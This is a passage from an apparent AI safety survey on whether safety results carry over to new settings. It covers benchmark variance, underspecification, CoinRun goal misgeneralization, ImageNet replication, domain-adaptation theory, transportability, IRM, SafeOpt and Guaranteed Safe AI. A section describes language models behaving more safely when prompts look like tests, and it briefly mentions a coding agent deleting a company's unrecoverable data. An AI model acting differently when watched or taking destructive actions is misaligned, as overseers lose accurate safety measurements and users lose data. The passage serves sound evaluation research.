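|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 to 48 | impossible to calculate |
| 2 | −4 to 44 | −136 to 176 |
| 3 | −3 to 43 | −30 to 70 |
| 5 | −2 to 42 | −10 to 50 |
| 10 | −1 to 41 | −4 to 44 |

The original result is still useful even when the interval is wide. With one benchmark, a known spread of 10 and no other information about the method, there is still about a 92% chance that the method helps at all on the next benchmark. With ten benchmarks, the estimate of the overall mean narrows to between 14 and 26. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure that a method usually helps long before they can say how much it will help in a particular new setting.

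For example, if the four SafeLife tasks used to test AUP were a random sample, the 95% prediction interval for the share of side effects it would leave in a fifth task would run from below zero, which is impossible, to about 130%. The chance that AUP would reduce side effects at all in that task would be about 93%.

Real benchmarks, however, are not a random sample. If well-known benchmarks over-represent failures that some method can already reduce, as Hooker's argument about test problems suggests, results may vary more in actual use than they do across those benchmarks.

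### Words and people

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised language experiments for treating participants, but not words, as a sample from a larger population. A difference in reading speed between two lists of words might reappear with new participants but disappear with new words. Clark proposed statistical tests that allow for both kinds of variation, and journals began to expect evidence that a result held beyond the words in the experiment.

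In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this type. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both, detected nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should have. Clark's tests avoided this problem but were too strict when people or words varied little.

The worked example would produce errors on a similar scale. With a spread of 10 and a standard error of 1.5, a method whose overall mean is zero would show a statistically significant gain or loss on about 77% of benchmarks. Each effect would be real on its own benchmark, but it would be an error to publish one of the gains as evidence that the method works in general.

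Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends the criticism to tasks, research sites and anything else that psychologists want to generalise over but treat as fixed. He argues that they often draw broad verbal conclusions from statistics that support only much narrower ones. A claim that a method "reduces deception" has the same defect when it is based on the standard error from one deception benchmark.

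### Identical training, different models

The variance model gives the size of the deviations but not their cause, which may be that the training procedure does not determine which model it produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently on other data, and the developer cannot tell which one they have by testing on the training distribution.

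D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both with β = 0.8 and D = 2 and with β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 8% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 40% in the second. They found that a fitting program's arbitrary starting value for D determined which forecast it produced.

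They then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They also made 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, varying only the last stage of training. The table gives average percentage accuracy, with the standard deviation among the copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
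|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Copies with almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures differed by several points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones.

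This experiment also tests for underspecification. Researchers retrain the model with different seeds and compare the copies on the new benchmark. If the copies agree on the old benchmark but scatter on the new one, the training procedure has left performance on the new one undetermined. If they all drop by the same amount, the drop has another cause. Underspecification explains only a small part of the drop on pixelated pictures, where the average ResNet-50 lost 56 points and the copies differed by only two or three. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores few of the possible models, so the scatter among copies is a conservative measure of underspecification.

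In an experiment on gender stereotypes, researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' agreement with human judgements ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession varied much more, from 0.3 to 0.7. A bias test on one version would therefore be a poor guide to the bias of another version from the same training procedure.

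Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, but a developer can repeat just the last stage of training. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of an eye-scan classifier, varying only that stage. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

### The coin at the end of the level

Sometimes every copy of a model makes the same mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

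Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward throughout training, so the training data did not determine which of them the agent should learn. The agent learned to go right, and this result was consistent across random seeds, so comparing copies trained with different seeds would not have exposed the problem. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

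Researchers can test for this kind of shortcut by separating features that always occurred together in training. Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues also made the wall permeable to see whether agents were heading for the wall or just going right. Agents continued through the wall all 114 times they reached it. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

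An average score can hide the shortcut, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59% would look like evidence that the agent was trying to get the coin.

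More varied training data can remove a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere. But a similar experiment by Langosco and colleagues, with cheese in the corner of a maze, required much more variety, because the agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in a large region.

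Developers also need to know which feature to vary, and the agent's internal state may not reveal it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), CoinRun agents could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. That internal state appeared not to represent the coin at all, so moving the coin could not trigger a request.

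### The best of a hundred methods

A gain can also shrink because of how researchers chose the method. Suppose they try 100 methods on one benchmark, with the same spread and standard error as before, and none of the methods has any effect on average. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring method will show a gain of about 25 points, but its expected gain on the next benchmark is zero.

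Testing on new items from the same benchmark would not reveal this, because nearly all of the 25 points are a true effect on that benchmark and would appear again in a fresh sample. Holding out part of the data protects against fitting particular items, but not against choosing a method that happens to suit the benchmark.

Usually some methods really are better than others. If their overall means vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will show a gain of about 28, and researchers should expect a gain elsewhere of

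28 × 5² / (5² + 10² + 1.5²),

or about 6 points. The three jailbreak teams that tuned on a single benchmark and made little average difference to other scores may have been affected by this kind of selection.

To separate selection from the other causes, researchers can also test a random sample of the rejected methods on the second benchmark. If selection is the main cause and the benchmarks are equally difficult, those methods should gain about as much on the second benchmark, on average, as on the first. The winner's gain should shrink, and it should shrink more if the winner was the best of 100 methods than if it was the best of 10. If the rejected methods' gains shrink as much as the winner's, selection is not the main cause.

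### Recognising a test

A language model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. This need not involve a plan to deceive anyone, because safety training on test-like scenarios could teach a model to be careful only when it sees something similar. Suppose a fraction p of a benchmark's items look like tests to the model. The measured rate of harmful behaviour is then

p × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − p) × (rate when it doesn't).

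Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 20% of the others. On a benchmark where it recognises 90% of the items, its rate of harmful behaviour is 2.9%. On a more realistic benchmark, where it recognises 30%, the rate is 14.3%. The two results differ by a factor of about five for the same model, and both understate its rate of 20% in real use.

Researchers can check whether a model recognises that it is being tested by writing each item in two versions that differ only in the signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name. D'Amour and colleagues call comparisons between matched inputs contrastive evaluations. Because any rewording can affect an answer, researchers can add a control version that changes other details just as noticeably. If behaviour worsens only when the signs of a test are removed, recognition of the test is the likely cause.

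The evaluation prompt that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used also asked for caution, so it doesn't show how often models recognise a test unaided and can't replace this check. A negative result from matched items would be inconclusive too, because a model may use signs that the researchers have not noticed.

### New pictures for an old benchmark

Image classification provides strong evidence that results can carry over. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the new ImageNet set, accuracy fell but the ranking of classifiers held. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same test pictures for almost ten years, so the classifiers should have been heavily selected to suit those pictures. Later classifiers had been through more of this tuning, so their advantage over earlier ones should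 have shrunk on the new pictures.

The opposite happened. On ImageNet, the accuracies approximately followed

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both in percent. A classifier that scored 70% on the old pictures would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The gap between them grew from 10 points to 11. On CIFAR-10, each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 on the new one.

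The classifiers' ranking changed little. The classifier that ranked first on the old ImageNet pictures ranked third on the new ones, the one that had ranked fourth moved up to first, and AlexNet, a famous early network, stayed in 64th place. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was unlikely to explain the lower scores, though they could not rule out that it had reduced every classifier's score by about the same amount.

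The researchers attributed most of the drop to how people had selected the pictures. Paid workers had marked which candidate pictures showed a given object. The researchers built one test set from the pictures that workers marked most often, and accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. They built another from pictures that workers had marked about as often as the original ones, and accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test. Every picture in both new sets had a correct label and came from the same website. The choice among them changed average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the difference between AlexNet's successors and the best classifiers they tested.

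If a new benchmark lowers every classifier's score equally, the differences between classifiers stay the same. The gain from a safety method is also a difference, between the scores of a model with the method and the same model without it, so the method can keep its advantage on a benchmark that is harder for both. The gain on one benchmark becomes a poor predictor of the gain on the next when the change affects one model's score more than the other's.

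### When the order should hold

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how scores could change while the order stays the same. Each classifier has a skill s and each picture a difficulty t, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the average accuracy is

Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1)).

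For any m and v, the more skilled classifier has the higher accuracy, so the order cannot change. Plotting the two sets of scores on the Φ⁻¹ scale produces a straight line, as in the forecasts by Mukherjee and colleagues of how far a behaviour will spread. Recht and colleagues presented this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The model also implies that some of the between-benchmark spread is harmless. If a method raises a score from 60% to 80% on one benchmark, the same improvement in skill would raise it from 23% to 44% on a benchmark one unit harder on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and from 89% to 97% on a benchmark one unit easier. The gains are 20, 21 and 7 points, even though the method has done equally well in all three cases. Comparing gains on the Φ⁻¹ scale instead of in percentage points would remove this part of the spread.

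Models can rank differently on different benchmarks when success depends on more than one skill. For example, HarmBench rewards refusal and OR-Bench-Hard penalises it, so no adjustment for difficulty will make their rankings agree.

How different the models are also matters. Under the variance model, the expected correlation between scores on two benchmarks is

A² / (A² + B² + s²),

where A is the standard deviation of the models' overall means, B is the standard deviation of their deviations on each benchmark, and s is now the standard error. With B at 10 and s at 1.5, the correlation is 0.90 if A is 30, 0.49 if A is 10, and 0.08 if A is 3. This may be why Recht and colleagues found a stable order and D'Amour and colleagues did not. The ImageNet classifiers in the replication ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by about a tenth of a point.

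More recent work supports the idea that rankings transfer between similar tasks, especially when each benchmark averages over many datasets. *STRABLE* (2026) compares methods for making predictions from tables that contain text. It treats its datasets as a sample from a larger population and estimates that two independent benchmarks of 54 datasets each would put 93% of pairs of methods in the same order. In *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, the top five of 13 models were the same five as on a general benchmark, a match that has a one in 1,287 chance of occurring between random rankings.

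Synthetic data can also preserve the ranking of models. *SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 models that turn text into lists of numbers by how well those lists help sort texts by subject. Its synthetic texts gave rankings similar to those from two natural collections, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 in an earlier comparison of fewer models. The two natural collections agreed more closely with each other, at 0.96, though this difference may not be real.

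Rankings changed much more when researchers went from testing an ability to testing tasks that are supposed to require it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' ranks on tests of common sense with their ranks on practical tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the top three seldom matched. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) describes a "benchmark lottery", in which even modest changes to the set of tasks can change which model ranks first when researchers compare many models.

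Rankings can also stay stable for an uninteresting reason. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) examines a benchmark for methods that predict which existing image classifier will work best on a new dataset. One large network, ResNet-152, came first on eight of the ten datasets, so a fixed ranking based mostly on network size could score well without using any information about the dataset. When safety benchmarks track general capability, agreement among them may be equally uninformative.

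A company choosing between very different models can give some weight to one refusal benchmark. The benchmark is less informative when safety researchers compare two versions of one model whose scores differ by only a few points, as they often do. That comparison is more like ranking the 50 ResNet-50 copies by their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

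## What can theory guarantee about settings not yet seen?

The prediction intervals for the next benchmark depended on the assumption that it is a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. Any mathematical guarantee about unseen settings needs an assumption that links them to existing data. How useful the guarantee is depends largely on whether a developer can check that assumption.

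### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that no learning algorithm has a guaranteed advantage over any other without assumptions about the problems it will face. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad bowls, and 128 possible prediction rules. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no errors in one sequence, one error in three, two in another three, and three in the last. All 128 rules have the same record, including one that predicts the opposite of what happened the day before. If the eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

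The general theorem covers algorithms that learn to answer yes-or-no questions from labelled examples. If all labellings of the possible inputs are equally likely, every such algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its training data.

The No Free Lunch theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely. Under this assumption, each unseen answer is a fair coin toss however many examples the algorithm has seen, so learning is impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he ever advocated the assumption. His main point is that an algorithm that beats random guessing on some problems must do correspondingly worse on others, so anyone who prefers it needs a reason to expect the problems on which it does well.

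Even held-out tests need such a reason. Scientists usually choose between algorithms by picking the one with the lowest error on data held out from training. Averaged over all possible problems, picking the one with the highest error would work just as well. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine anyone choosing this way. He thinks the preference for held-out tests reflects an undisputed assumption about the world that nobody has managed to formalise.

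Wolpert argues that users of an algorithm must show that their problems suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified treating all problems as equally likely, or assigning them probabilities at all. They accept a weaker conclusion, that every algorithm working from data alone does badly on some problem that another algorithm handles well. In a standard textbook version, if the training examples cover at most half of the possible inputs, then for every algorithm there is a problem on which its expected error exceeds 25%, while another algorithm makes no errors.

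Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take a model as well as data. The model is a set of candidate rules chosen by the developer, and the algorithms' guarantees are relative to it. For example, an algorithm may be guaranteed to find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the set, given enough data. If the set contains no good rule, the guarantee still holds but is useless.

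### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a relative guarantee of this kind for a classifier that moves from one domain to another. The source domain supplies labelled training data, and the target domain is the new setting. Let H be the set of classifiers the developer is choosing from, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target inputs that classifier h gets wrong. Then

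ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the source and target domains differ, based on how often classifiers in H disagree in each domain. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between these shares over all pairs of classifiers. Researchers can estimate d without labels, because it doesn't depend on which classifier is right.

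The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in H achieves across the two domains. It equals ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h*, the best joint predictor, is the classifier with that lowest total.

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 0.02, the divergence is 0.6 and λ is 0.05. The target error is then at most

0.02 + 0.6/2 + 0.05 = 0.37.

The proof is easy to follow with these numbers. Suppose h* gets 2% of source inputs and 3% of target inputs wrong.

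1. In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 4% of the time.
2. Their rate of disagreement in the target domain can be at most 30 points higher, or 34%.
3. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong, which is at most 37% of the time.

The bound is a worst case, and the classifier's real target error could still be 2%. It also assumes that researchers know the divergence exactly. If they estimate it from m unlabelled examples in each domain, then with 95% probability the bound holds after adding

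4√[(2v log(2m) + log 40) / m],

where v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. With v at 10 and 10,000 examples from each domain, this adds 0.57 and raises the bound to 0.94. A million examples would bring it down to about 0.44. A linear lie-detection probe that reads 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, and would need about 260 million unlabelled examples from each domain to reduce the extra term to 0.1.

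λ is the more serious difficulty because measuring it requires labels from the target domain. If no single classifier does well in both domains, λ is large and the bound guarantees almost nothing, but a developer without target labels cannot tell whether this is so. For Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes, λ would be small only if one probe worked on both the old dataset and the new one.

Developers can try to reduce the divergence by transforming the data so that the domains look alike, as CORAL does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which covers the theory of deep learning, explains that this may not help, because the information that distinguishes the domains may also be needed to predict the labels, or the domains may require different decision rules. This may be one reason CORAL gained so little over plain training.

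A few labels from the target domain help more directly. Ben-David and colleagues considered training on a weighted average of the source and target errors, with weight α on the target. This average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). With the numbers above, this limit falls from 0.35 when α is 0 to 0.035 when α is 0.9. But giving a small sample a large weight makes the result noisier, so the best α depends on how many target labels the developer has.

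### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Developers often assume that the correct label for a given input is the same in both domains, even if some inputs are more common in one of them. Researchers call this covariate shift. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for successful learning. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if either is missing, covariate shift does not make up for it, whatever algorithm the developer uses.

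In one example, points lie at tiny equal intervals between 0 and 1. The source domain contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target domain contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Each available classifier labels every point below some threshold 1 and every other point 0. Covariate shift holds because no point appears in both domains with different labels. The divergence is tiny because every interval contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points. Yet the best classifier for the source domain is wrong about nearly every target point.

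A better algorithm would not solve this, because it would have received exactly the same data if the target labels had all been 0. Whatever classifier it returns, the error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so the classifier must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The CoinRun agents' training was similarly ambiguous about whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

Another common approach gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The best single threshold for the source is 0.7, which labels every target input 0. Reweighting gives most weight to the source examples above 0.9, which have label 1, so the algorithm labels every target input 1 instead. This cuts the error from 100% to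 zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. In the second case the labelling rule differs between domains, but Ben-David and colleagues show that a similar ambiguity arises under covariate shift, where the rule stays the same, if source and target inputs are placed at alternating points.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is discouraging for language models, which can receive a practically endless variety of prompts. But they also describe settings where most of the data can be unlabelled examples from the target domain, which are often much cheaper to collect.

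*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a more recent approach called testable learning with distribution shift. An algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a classifier with low target error or reject the target data. A lie detector with this property would be valuable because the Apollo probe's threshold stopped working on trained lies without any warning. But the algorithm cannot detect a change in the labelling rule from unlabelled data, so it still has to assume something about the labels.

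### Carrying an effect to a new population

Safety researchers often want to know the effect of a method, such as how much a kind of training reduces harm, rather than the error of a classifier. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study when researchers can apply an effect measured by experiment to a new population that they can only observe. They call this transportability. Researchers first draw a selection diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects and a node S points to anything that works differently in the new population. A small example is

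S → Z → Y ← X.

Let X be a kind of safety training, Y harm, and Z the type of task, either chat or tool use. The arrow from S to Z means that a company's real workload contains a different mixture of tasks from the benchmark. There is no arrow from S to Y, which means that training has the same effect on a given type of task in both places. Under these assumptions,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over the values of z.

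The asterisk marks the new population, and do(x) means that researchers set X themselves instead of observing it. They measure the effect separately for each type of task, then average the results, weighting each type by its share of the new population.

Suppose training reduces harm by 20 percentage points on chat tasks and by 5 on tool tasks. On a benchmark with 80% chat tasks and 20% tool tasks, the average reduction is 17 points. If a company's tasks are 20% chat and 80% tool, the predicted reduction there is 8 points. Researchers can make this prediction without causing or observing any harm at the company.

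The diagram can also show that such a prediction is impossible. Suppose the deployed agent has real passwords, so its mistakes do more damage than mistakes on the same type of task in the benchmark. The diagram then needs an arrow from S to Y, and the benchmark data and the company's task mixture are not enough to calculate how training affects harm at the company without further evidence on that effect.

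In a third case, the populations differ in an intermediate step. Suppose training reduces harm by making the agent ask for confirmation. On the benchmark, 2% of tasks end in harm when it asks and 30% when it doesn't. If it asks in 90% of benchmark tasks, the overall harm rate is 4.8%. If a different scaffold makes it ask in only 50% of real tasks, researchers can observe this and predict a rate of 16%. This works only if no hidden factor affects both asking and harm. For example, difficult tasks might make the agent less likely to ask and more likely to cause damage.

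*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) states that an effect is transportable exactly when the available data determine a single value for it in every causal model that fits the diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl also developed a complete procedure that checks whether an effect is transportable and, if it is, produces a formula for it. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) includes diagrams for which transport is impossible.

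The guarantee depends on the diagram being right, and leaving out an arrow is a strong claim. If researchers omit the arrow from S to Y because nobody thought of the passwords, the procedure will return the same formula as before and the prediction will be wrong. Still, a diagram makes that claim explicit, so a critic can point to the missing arrow.

### Features that stay the same

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn what stays the same from data, without a diagram. It looks for a way of representing inputs, Φ, that allows one classifier w to be the best possible in every training domain at once. If R_e is the average error in domain e, IRM minimises

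Σ R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w is optimal for Φ in every domain e.

In Colored MNIST, the best way to use colour varies between domains but the best way to use a digit's shape does not, so IRM should keep shape and discard colour.

IRM assumes that whatever is stable across the training domains will remain stable in new ones. This can fail when there are few training domains. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and a classifier can use two unreliable features. In one training domain their averages are 3 and 1 times the label, and in the other they are 1 and 3 times the label, so their sum averages 4 times the label in both. If each feature has independent noise of variance 1, the sign of the sum is right 99.8% of the time in both training domains, and it is the best classifier based on the sum in both. IRM would select it over a truly stable feature that is right only 90% of the time. In a new domain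 where the averages are −3 and −1 times the label, this classifier would be wrong 99.8% of the time.

A third training domain in which both averages equal the label would expose the problem, because the sum would then average only twice the label. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in their linear model, IRM can fail unless there are more training domains than unreliable features. For nonlinear models, they showed that it can fail badly when the new data are too different from the training data, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

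In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) raised a separate objection to the simplified linear version of IRM that developers use. This version can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems close to those that motivated IRM, and can do worse in new domains than plain training. This happens even with unlimited data from each domain, and random sampling makes it worse. These results fit Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, in which IRM did not beat plain training on average.

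### Exploring without leaving the safe region

The guarantees above concern errors after training. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to avoid harm while it is still learning. One application is choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Doctors want the most effective setting but cannot try settings at random because some could be painful.

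Let f(x) be the unknown value of setting x, and let h be the lowest acceptable value. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of f. SafeOpt starts from a seed set of settings already known to be safe and assumes that f is smooth, so that similar settings have similar values.

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model gives every setting a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x).
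2. It calculates a confidence interval, μ(x) ± √β σ(x), for every setting. It also keeps the limits from earlier rounds, so the intervals can only get narrower.
3. It expands the safe set. If ℓ(x) is the lower end of the interval for a safe setting x, and f can change by at most L per unit of distance d, then x′ is also safe when ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
4. It finds the safe settings that might have the highest value and those that might help to expand the safe set further. From these it tries the setting with the widest interval, then returns to the first step.

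Suppose the measure is comfort, with h at 0 and L at 2. If comfort at a current of 5 is at least 3, SafeOpt can treat every current up to 6.5 as safe, because comfort at 6.5 must be at least 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0. If it then tries 6.5 and finds comfort is at least 1, it can extend the safe range to 7.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting close to the best it can safely reach. It may not find the best setting overall. If a painful range separates two comfortable ones, SafeOpt may start in one and never be able to show that the other is safe.

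If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. If comfort actually falls by 4 for each unit of current, comfort at 6.5 could be 3 − 4 × 1.5 = −3, although SafeOpt has marked that setting as safe. A wrong seed is even more dangerous, because the first trial could hurt the patient.

The confidence intervals depend on a second measure of smoothness, the RKHS norm of f. This norm is large when f changes in ways that the Gaussian process treats as unusual. Sui and colleagues set the width of the intervals with

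β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial, δ is the permitted chance of failure, γ measures how much the trials can reveal about f, and B is an upper limit on the square of the norm. If B is too low, the intervals can be too narrow, and the lower end ℓ(x) may be higher than the true value. SafeOpt can then mark a harmful setting as safe even when L is correct.

A limit of this kind always exists when there are finitely many settings and the Gaussian process is of a common type, but the user has to know a numerical value for it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that, in practically relevant cases, it currently appears impossible to derive one from reasonable prior knowledge. Setting the limit too low easily leads to unsafe trials, and setting it much too high can stop the algorithm from exploring at all. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its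 ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms like SafeOpt cannot at present be made reliably safe in practice while they depend on this limit. It also notes that common implementations replace the theoretical β with rules of thumb, which removes the guarantee.

One alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on L and a limit on the noise, which engineers may find easier to judge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that users don't know these numbers either, and that L is also hard to estimate. Its own algorithm estimates the norm from the data, erring on the high side, and has a safety proof. The proof must rely on its own assumptions, because a narrow dip between the tested settings would increase the norm without changing any measurement.

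SafeOpt also assumes that a trial doesn't change the situation for later trials. This assumption fails when an agent deletes a database or pushes a box into a corner. Sui and colleagues mention earlier work that lets an agent visit only situations from which it can probably recover. That approach covers more problems, but a safe strategy may not exist and the algorithms are more complicated. Kosoy's argument about traps implies that an agent needs outside information. In SafeOpt, that information comes from the seed set and the smoothness assumption.

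Applying SafeOpt to language model prompts would require a measure of distance under which nearby prompts lead to similar amounts of harm. Ordinary measures of text similarity may not work, since adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Some theorists ask what an agent must have learned if it works well in many settings. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that makes nearly the best decision under a large enough range of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, regardless of its architecture or training. Roughly, the changes that make such an agent switch decisions reveal which causes and probabilities it has taken into account. The result covers decisions that do not alter the variables the reward depends on, such as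 a doctor's diagnosis.

CoinRun illustrates the idea, although its agents do change their surroundings. An agent that finds the coin wherever the coin is placed must have learned that the reward depends on the coin, not the wall.

The theorem doesn't give developers a test for robustness because it assumes good performance under many shifts, which is what they want to establish. They could instead use it to predict failure, since an agent without an adequate causal model must fail under some shift in the range. But they would first have to show that the agent lacks such a model, and a probe's failure to find one is weak evidence.

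A causal model does not make an agent safe either. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can use the same model to find good strategies for any objective, which would include harmful ones. Their result is therefore more about what an agent needs to be competent than about how it will use that competence.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this work to agents that pursue many goals over several steps. It gives an algorithm for recovering an agent's model of its environment and suggests that future work could use the recovered model to debug the agent's behaviour. But it also proves that an agent that maximises only its immediate reward can behave optimally without learning how its actions change the environment. The theory suits agents that receive goals in a formal language, such as "reach A and then B", but users usually give language models goals in ordinary English,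 where it may be unclear what counts as success. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues similar results, called selection theorems, for agents that make decisions under uncertainty.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to make proof a central part of AI safety, through a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their system's safety. The paper compares this requirement with the standards for critical infrastructure and argues that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with those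 without them.

A critic can accept the proof and still doubt the world model. Suppose a verifier proves, in a model where backups are stored separately, that a coding agent will never delete data the company cannot restore. PocketOS did not store its backups separately, so the proof would have been correct for the model and the company would still have lost its data. As with SafeOpt's smoothness assumption, checking the proof would not reveal the error in the model.

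The specification is just as difficult to write, for the same reasons that a penalty for side effects is difficult to design. A list of banned disruptions will be incomplete, and a ban on all irreversible changes would block some legitimate jobs. It is also hard for a verifier to prove anything about the behaviour of very large neural networks.

Defenders have reasonable answers for some systems. A verifier could check each plan or program an AI produces, which is usually easier than checking the network that wrote it. Engineers could build uncertainty into the world model and make it deliberately pessimistic. They already have well-tested models of some machines and industrial processes, so a proof about a controller for one of these could be very valuable. A general-purpose assistant is much harder to cover because its world model would have to include whatever its users connect it to,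 including details such as where each company keeps its backups.

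## How should a safety result be tested before it is called general?

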